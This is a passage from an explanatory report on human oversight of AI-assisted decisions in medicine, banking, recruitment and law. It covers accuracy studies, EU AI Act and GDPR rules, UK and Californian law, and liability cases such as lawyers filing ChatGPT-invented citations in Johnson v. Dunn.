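*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) shows why an organisation should measure the AI system's accuracy alone, as well as professionals' accuracy with and without it. Clinicians assessed disease of the larynx before anyone had examined it with a camera, first unaided and then with a card from an AI system. Their accuracy rose from 49.8 to 56.8 per cent, but the system alone was 71.4 per cent accurate, so they left much of its potential unused. A hospital that measured only the clinicians' improvement would miss this and conclude that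 the combination works.

In 800 paired assessments, clinicians corrected 99 wrong answers after seeing the card and abandoned 43 right ones. The result was better for precancerous or malignant lesions, where mistakes are most serious. Clinicians identified 75.0 per cent of these with a version of the card, compared with 53.9 per cent before, while specificity fell only from 90.6 to 88.1 per cent. The figures for clinicians and AI are not perfectly comparable, because the system's accuracy counts each of the 192 patients once and the clinicians' figures include several assessments of some patients.

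The most important comparison depends on what the organisation expects of its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. The first is that people can take over when the system fails, so the organisation has to test how well they work without it. The second is that they detect errors, so their decisions with the AI should be better than the AI's own. The third is that people and AI together do better than either alone, which requires measuring people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

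Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes recording a person's initial judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final judgement, then examining the cases in which the AI was wrong. This separates reviewers who would have been wrong anyway from those the AI misled. Liu reanalysed public data and found that wrong advice lowered accuracy in an art task and a dermatology task. In the art task, participants who coped best with wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. An organisation that tests staff only on cases where the AI is wrong might therefore reward them for ignoring the AI.

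Gan and Gan add a way to estimate how well a person and a system should perform together. Here, d′ measures how well either one distinguishes faulty from sound cases, rather than how well a reviewer spots the AI's mistakes. If the two have independent evidence and the person makes full use of both sources, the squares of their d′ values add up. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.65 and a system with 2.5 should together reach √(1.65² + 2.5²), or about 3.0. If they reach only 2.5, the reviewer is either deferring to the system or looking at much the same evidence.

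The calculation assumes that the system reports a graded score. If it reports only pass or fail, the result will be lower even with an ideal reviewer. Testing the system alone is useful in any case, because regular tests on new cases from current work can show an organisation that the system has deteriorated before its reviewers notice.

### Checklists and tests

Regulators and auditors also have to decide what counts as evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers measure whether they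 detect problems, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

The checklist costs little to use, but Brandt could satisfy every item on it without overseeing effectively. A test would reveal this, but Langer and colleagues describe considerable obstacles to testing. Tests need people who can design and interpret experiments, which small companies may not be able to afford. Results from one setting may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. Some requirements also lack a correct answer to test against. For example, a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

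Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it would miss the problem in Brandt's case, where the checklist result looks clear. It seems better to use the checklist to find missing conditions and a test to check whether the conditions present have the intended effect. If reviewers have no way to stop the system, the organisation can fix that without a test. If everything appears to be in place and the decisions are important, it still needs at least a modest test.

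Langer and colleagues also worry that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Setting the standard in advance makes this harder. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. A bank could decide beforehand that it will reduce caseloads if officers miss more than a third of the planted errors. If they then miss 20 of 50, or 40 per cent, the margin of error is 14 points, so the bank can't be confident that the true rate is above a third. It would have to choose between running a larger test and reducing caseloads as a precaution.

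## What does the law require of employers and professionals?

No European law would settle the bank's choice between a larger test and smaller caseloads. The EU's AI Act requires employers to ensure overseers have competence, training and authority, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement. Neither specifies a minimum review time or how many errors a reviewer must catch.

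### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this category. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit assessment and eligibility for public benefits. The head-CT software would normally come under Annex I, as a medical device, and the municipality's recruitment tool under Annex III.

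According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk under the draft guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A provider also can't avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes them.

An employer can also become a provider without building anything. If a recruiter starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot whose provider has clearly excluded such uses, her employer has changed the system's intended purpose. The employer may then have to meet a provider's obligations, including those on design.

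The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so it generally excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people. The German bank's traffic light used fixed if-then rules and so may not count as an AI system, although it contributed as much to the refusal of the man with the severance pay as a learning system could have. The GDPR does not distinguish between rule-based and learning systems.

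### Later dates and a weaker training duty

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. For Annex III systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. They said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

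High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a bank could buy an unchanged credit-scoring system in 2029 and have none of the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The effect of the exemption will depend on which software updates count as significant changes, since few AI systems stay the same for years.

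The Omnibus also weakened the duty of AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. But an employer could probably satisfy it by providing a sensible course, even if staff learned little from it. Article 26, which the Omnibus left unchanged, sets a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

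### Article 14 and the design of the system

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is addressed mainly to providers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deliver them in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
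- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

The first three correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

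Awareness of automation bias is the least convincing requirement. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who were offered faulty advice did considerably worse despite their training. A provider could meet this requirement by warning the loan officer on screen that she might trust the system too much, without indicating when that is likely to happen.

Interpretation tools can also make decisions worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for described patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output *correctly*, so an explanation that misleads them arguably fails this requirement, however clear it is. Finding out whether an explanation misleads would require testing it on users.

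The power to override sounds stronger because it has to exist "in any particular situation". That is difficult to reconcile with the cut-off version of the recruitment tool, where nobody sees the candidates below the threshold. If the municipality can lower the threshold or open a rejected file, that would satisfy a literal reading, but no recruiter would have a reason to do either for a candidate she has never heard of.

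The law requires a second person only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because Cymek found that the second of two checkers may spend less time when she can see the first one's marks. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, where a wrong match can do particular harm.

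### Article 26 and the employer

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital, bank or public authority that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell applicants, customers and others when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them.

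This list does not include time. A benefit office that gives its caseworker 63 seconds per file could argue that she is competent, trained and authorised to change any decision. A court might well reply that she lacks the necessary support, because her authority is of little use if she has no time to open the file. This seems the better reading, but no court has adopted it. The same article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which an employer will naturally take to include setting caseloads.

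To the extent that a deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank that designs its own application form, for example, controls what goes in. If the form regularly omits income that matters for repayment, the bank has a problem under this rule, however good its officers are. The rule is more useful than it looks because it could reach the decisive point at the beginning of the process, whereas most oversight duties concern the person at the end.

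Banks get a partial exception because they can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so they don't have to run two parallel systems. Whether their customers are equally well protected depends on how supervisors apply those older rules to AI.

### Logs and explanations

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the systems worked, identify risks and monitor them. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For a credit or recruitment system, it doesn't expressly require a record of which documents the reviewer opened, whether she overrode the output or why.

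*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs, which mainly record inputs, outputs, versions and errors, miss the breakdowns in delegation, role clarity and the exercise of oversight that cause many serious failures. The critique is fair. A deployer may also need better records because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully and fairly. If the organisation claims that a human was meaningfully involved, a log with no trace of that person's work is weak support for the claim.

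Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short. Nick van Terheyden, the physician whose blood test Cigna refused to pay for, won his appeal seven months after the test. A deployer should keep the logs at least until the deadlines for complaints and appeals have passed. It should delete them when they are no longer needed, because the GDPR also limits how long it may store personal data.

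Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether or not a human took part, so it covers the many decisions that a professional signs after looking at a score.

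The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. The right granted by Article 86 therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

Opinions differ on how useful the right to explanation will be. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published a more sceptical view, that the right will remain secondary to its GDPR equivalent because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The American bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed point to another difficulty. A deployer can't explain the main elements of a decision if its system doesn't reveal them, so its ability to comply depends on what it demanded from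 the provider when it bought the system.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU interpreted in the SCHUFA case, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

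These rights would have helped the man with the severance pay, since the form gave him nowhere to express his point of view, but he would have them only if the refusal was solely automated. If the officer was meaningfully involved, Article 22 doesn't apply to her decision, and he depends on her to call him. An organisation therefore has an incentive to put a person at the end of an automated process and describe that person's involvement as meaningful.

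Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In the SCHUFA case, another company supplied the lender with a score. Nobody disputed that a computer produced it, but it was harder to establish whether the score was itself a decision. The CJEU held that it is if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a bank employee signs off at the next stage.

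The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. A credit agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it produces such a score. It usually has no contract with the consumer, so it must rely on consent or a specific law. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted whether German law was sufficient, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

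The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". It is unclear, for example, what would follow if a recruiter rejected 60 per cent of the candidates a tool ranked low. The legal status of the provider's product then depends on how its customers behave, which the provider may not know. A provider that describes its tool as mere support would be wise to find out how often customers depart from its output.

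In a 2025 judgment on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU also addressed trade secrecy, which SCHUFA had invoked. The court held that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that considers this information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

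Lawmakers may change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception much easier to use. *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, reports that the Council of the EU has agreed its position on the wider package. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the Council's changes to the GDPR, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, does not mention Article 22. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

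### How regulators recognise token involvement

In guidelines that predate the AI Act, European data protection authorities agreed that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Courts have applied similar reasoning. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

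The Dutch data protection authority gave more detail in guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it put out for consultation in 2025. The guidance covers people, technology, process and organisational governance. The authority cites time pressure and unclear interfaces as reasons a reviewer may have no real influence. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is devoted to Article 14 of the AI Act. It is based on the Act's 2024 text, which is still current on this point.

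The EDPS's 2025 report usefully proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. The report expressly offers no legal interpretation, but this approach would avoid disputes about whether a particular click was a decision and would require the organisation to plan for the possibility that the operator's click adds nothing.

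In May 2026, the EDPS followed this with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which is much more specific than the AI Act. It asks whether:

- the job description expressly allows operators to override the system
- operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- each operator has a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while reviewing
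- more than one person independently reviews decisions with legal effects or a high impact, with a procedure for resolving disagreements
- the organisation records and analyses every override
- it regularly tests how well operators decide without the system, and plants anomalies to see whether they notice
- failures lead to an analysis of their causes instead of a search for a scapegoat

An organisation that could honestly tick every item on the checklist would have dealt with most of the problems in the Polish job centres and at naviHealth. Under the checklist, an organisation also shouldn't use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly until someone has fixed it. Providers rarely mention this in their brochures.

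In its checklist, the EDPS suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, but this would not distinguish Adler from Brandt, who override equally often although only Adler improves the decisions. Pairing it with the error detection rate, which the EDPS also lists, would avoid this problem. The EDPS also asks organisations to measure how quickly operators react, which a manager could easily turn into pressure to work faster.

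The checklist is not legally binding. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and says it is not a formal test of compliance. A bank can use it, and a national regulator could ask why the bank's arrangements fall short of it, but neither is required to.

### The United Kingdom permits more automation

The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Article 22 allowed significant automated decisions only in the three exceptional cases, whereas the new rules generally permit them, with tighter restrictions if they use sensitive data such as information about health or ethnicity.

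In return, the organisation must provide safeguards. It has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British bank could therefore refuse loans automatically and have a person review a refusal if the customer complains. This suits refusals the bank can reverse, as long as customers know they can complain and do so. Patients appealed against few of the American insurers' refusals, which suggests that a right to human review on request will leave many mistakes uncorrected.

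The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When assessing whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The definition states what EU regulators had to infer from the word "solely", but it doesn't mention time, training or authority.

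British employers have to turn to the ICO's guidance on AI for standards on human review. It expects reviewers to have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the output, consider all the available data and take other relevant factors into account. This is close to the European test, but the consequences of failing it differ. A British organisation whose reviewer turns out to be a formality may often continue as long as it provides the safeguards.

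### A decision reserved for clinicians in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates only certain health insurers' decisions about whether treatment is medically necessary. An AI system may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, and they must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances.

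The statute therefore specifies who decides and what they must look at, while the AI Act leaves both largely to the deployer. The statute also bars a tool from basing its determination solely on a group dataset and requires it to take account of the individual patient's clinical information. Such a rule matters for programs like nH Predict, which relies on comparisons with other patients, although the Medicare Advantage plans in the UnitedHealth case are subject mainly to federal rules.

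SB 1120 also covers algorithms and other software tools, and applies to reviews both before and after treatment. Cigna's arguments that PxDx is not AI and reviews claims only after treatment would therefore not exempt a similar program. If an insurer's doctors signed refusals for lack of medical necessity in batches, without considering the patients' histories, this would very likely violate the law.

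Even so, the statute sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. An insurer could display a short extract from the history next to the refusal button and claim that the physician had considered the history. But because the statute requires the physician to consider particular information, an investigator can ask which parts of the record the physician opened and compare the time spent with the length of the file.

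### Lawyers and the people they supervise

Lawyers have long signed work that others prepared. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly all US states have adopted in some form, make partners and managers responsible for arrangements that keep the firm's work up to professional standards. A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties.

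In 2024, the association's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do. How much they have to verify depends on the tool and the task, so a list of ideas for a negotiation needs less checking than citations in a court filing. Managers must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must see that staff receive training. The opinion is advisory, but state bodies that discipline lawyers apply rules much like those it interprets.

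Under the official comment on the duty of diligence, a lawyer must control her workload so that she can handle each matter competently. The AI Act has no such requirement. A lawyer with 400 AI-drafted letters to sign in a day can't defend herself just by saying that her firm assigned them, because the duty is hers as well as the firm's. Under the rules, junior lawyers remain bound by professional standards when they follow instructions, but they don't break those standards by accepting a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question.

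A professional duty gives a professional an argument to use against her employer. A lawyer who refuses to approve files unread can point to a rule that also binds the partner, while a caseworker who does the same may look uncooperative. But if the firm ignores the duty, the lawyer may have to choose between her job and her obligations. The duty works best where managers belong to the same profession and answer to the same body, which is usual in law firms and much less so in banks and benefit offices.

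### Authority, information and time

The rules differ most in how they treat time:

| Rule | Authority to change the outcome | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | About the system, its limits and its output | Not mentioned; perhaps part of "necessary support" |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | Required for involvement to count | All relevant data | Only as evidence of token involvement |
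| EDPS checklist (voluntary) | Includes halting the system without reprisal | Plain-language reasons and confidence scores | Maximum workload per shift, without a figure |
| UK Act of 2025, with ICO guidance | Expected by the guidance | All available data and other relevant factors | Not mentioned in the Act |
| California's SB 1120 | Reserved for a clinician | Patient's history and circumstances, provider's recommendation | No minimum |
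| Model Rules for US lawyers | Lawyer remains responsible for the work | Understanding of the tool, verification suited to the task | Workload must allow competent work |

Human oversight that exists only on paper does not satisfy any of these rules. But an employer can present a job description, a training certificate and a stop button as evidence of authority and competence, and an inspector who doesn't examine caseloads may accept it. The AI Act is particularly vulnerable to this problem because most of what it requires can exist without anyone using it. The Act also focuses on information about the AI system, which would not have revealed the severance payment.

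Critics regard the law's wording on oversight as too loose. The EDPS warned in 2025 that rules built on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear or insufficiently detailed obligations. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a practitioner who worries that humans do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result. Employers must appoint a competent overseer, but the experiments show that competent people often miss an AI system's errors.

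There is good reason for flexible wording, however. The AI Act covers border control, exam marking, recruitment and medical devices, and no single review time would suit them all. The EDPS similarly notes that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. A fixed rule could also prevent arrangements that work. For example, a law requiring two full readings of every mammogram would have ruled out the MASAI approach.

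The law's wording is flexible, so someone has to decide what it means for a particular job. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and standards bodies are working on technical standards, but delays to those standards were the main reason for postponing the rules. Until the guidelines and standards are published, employers have to interpret words such as "necessary" and "proportionate" themselves, and they have a financial interest in how those words are interpreted.

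The defence justifies letting the employer choose the number, but not letting the employer go without one. The EDPS checklist suggests a reasonable compromise by asking for a maximum workload without prescribing it. A benefit office would have to write down how long a proper check takes and how it arrived at that figure. If it settled on five minutes, it could hardly assign a caseworker 400 files a day. An inspector could also compare the figure with the logs.

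## Who is blamed or held liable when an assisted decision does harm?

After someone is harmed, courts and professional bodies have to decide who should pay or face punishment. Suppose the man whose small head bleed went unnoticed suffers permanent brain damage. He could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the provider of the AI system, and he could complain to the radiologist's licensing body. He would have to prove something different in each case.

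### Four legal routes

A claim for professional negligence concerns the radiologist's own conduct. As Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a patient in the United States or Germany must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. A missed bleed alone doesn't prove a breach, because competent radiologists miss some too. The patient has to show that a reasonably careful colleague would have found it, and that earlier treatment would have spared him at least some of the damage. In the US, a lay jury typically decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

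Using an AI system doesn't change this test. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. But the system can make negligence harder to prove. If nobody can tell how it reached its output, it is difficult to establish what caused an error, according to another review, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*.

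The hospital can be liable in two ways. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself, so the man would have to prove that the radiologist was negligent while doing her job. He could also claim that the hospital itself was careless, for example by setting the system's threshold too high or giving her too many scans. This second claim covers decisions by the people who designed her working conditions, but he could hardly prove it without internal documents. It also has little precedent where language models are involved, which the musculoskeletal review attributes partly to the models' disclaimers and their advice to consult a professional.

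Product liability claims are made against the provider. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The man would have to prove that the system was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the provider was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect or the causal link once he has shown that it is likely. The provider can't reduce what it owes him by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error, even if it relies on human oversight as a safety measure.

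The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore does not help the man with the severance pay or a job candidate whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejected.

In disciplinary proceedings, a professional body decides whether someone broke its rules. It can find a breach even if nobody was harmed, and a patient who complains normally receives no compensation. The professional can still face a large bill. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer must pay the regulator C$31,150.

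The man needs records for almost all of this, and other people hold them. He may not know that software put his scan low on the list. To prove causation, he would have to find out when the radiologist opened the scan, what the system showed her and which version was running. The UnitedHealth patients obtained an order for comparable documents only after suing. Under the new directive, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and the court presumes a defect if the provider refuses. If nobody kept the records, the person with the burden of proof, normally the patient, usually loses.

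### What mock jurors think of a missed bleed

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers ask members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published such an experiment in June 2025, in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists being sued (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the cases, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

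In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and half did so when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. With five groups, this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly three quarters sided with the patient. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

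Some of this extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had a cue that a colleague working without AI would have lacked. But jurors know that the warning was correct, which she didn't know when she dismissed it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and that the system flags 18 of these and 98 of the 980 without one. More than four in five flags are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. Jurors who don't hear these figures may assume that she ignored a system that is almost always right.

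People seem less likely to side with the patient when they hear about the system's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told how often the system's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic, and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

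A second experiment varied how the radiologist used the AI. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan only after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist reads it twice, once before seeing that result and again after.

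Of the 142 mock jurors told that the radiologist had read the images once, 106 (74.7 per cent) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 per cent) told of two readings. The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points (approximate 95 per cent confidence interval). The radiologist who read twice both formed an independent opinion first and took a second look, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two on jurors' decisions.

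Hospitals that want to limit their liability may therefore ask radiologists to read images before and after seeing the AI's result. This takes more time and could protect the hospital without protecting patients. In the experiment, the radiologist missed the bleed both times and the patient suffered the same damage. Judging heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice didn't make participants more accurate in a study by Schlicker and colleagues.

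The penalty for disagreement may also change how doctors practise. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "this will be used against you" if they are wrong. Patients then undergo additional scans and tests, and everyone pays for them. This is a danger when a system raises many false alarms, but the same pressure might help when the system is very accurate. In Playford and colleagues' study, cardiologists would have found more severe cases if they had disagreed with the software less often.

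Stored AI output can strengthen the effect. The review *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. These records help a patient prove what the radiologist saw, and they show a jury where the bleed was. Long before such systems existed, the radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. A hospital that stores the AI findings should therefore also store the system's error rates.

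### Following and rejecting treatment advice

Treatment decisions raise a different problem because an AI system may recommend departing from standard care. Legal scholars feared that doctors would avoid such advice to protect themselves. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with a story about a patient with ovarian cancer who is harmed after chemotherapy. The AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor accepts or rejects it. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

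When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the recommendation an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German doctors gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. The new American results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a survey experiment that used the same story with 2,000 Americans.

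On this evidence, a doctor is most exposed to blame or liability if she rejects both the AI's advice and standard care. Following unusual AI advice doesn't seem to increase her risk much. However, the test for similar ratings could rule out only medium-sized or larger differences. Every group's average rating was above the middle of the scale, so participants generally considered even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable. The ratings date from 2023 and 2024, and views of medical AI may have changed since.

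### Who answers for an AI-written note

Patients tend to hold doctors responsible for medical errors linked to AI note-taking software. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) studied software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, surveying 103 patients of a New York health system and observing and interviewing 18 clinicians. Asked who was responsible for medical errors linked to the software, 66 patients (64.1 per cent) chose physicians, 25 (24.3 per cent) vendors and 11 (10.7 per cent) hospitals.

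The order was different for data breaches, for which 76.7 per cent held the vendor responsible and only 5.8 per cent the physician. Patients evidently make a sensible distinction between a note that the physician can read and correct and a server that she has never seen.

The small figure for hospitals is harder to defend. A hospital chooses the software and decides how many patients a doctor sees in a day, which determines whether she has time to read the notes. One physician in the study feared that people would review notes less carefully. Another worried about liability if the software recorded every complaint and the doctor failed to address one. The clinicians accepted that they had the final say on a note, but were more likely than patients to think the hospital and the vendor shared responsibility.

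The patients in Lawrence and colleagues' study were mostly college-educated and all belonged to one health system, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Professionals also disagree. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one English NHS trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patients' outcomes but were unsure who would be liable if a system they relied on malfunctioned.

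### Five invented citations in Alabama

The clearest real cases involve lawyers who filed invented citations, because courts publish who wrote, checked and signed the document. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a prisoner named Frankie Johnson was suing a former head of the state's prisons. The law firm Butler Snow filed two motions for the former official. Johnson's lawyers and the judge could not find five of the authorities cited, because ChatGPT had made them up.

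William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two uncontroversial points and added the results without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second and approved it within about 15 minutes. The court divided the blame as follows:

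| Person or organisation | Part in the motions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Added the citations unchecked, against the firm's policy | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| Cranford | Signed and filed without checking them; did not know about ChatGPT | The same |
| Lunsford | Allowed his name on both motions and required nobody to check; did not know about ChatGPT | The same |
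| Another lawyer named on the first motion | Received drafts by email but did not work on them | Released |
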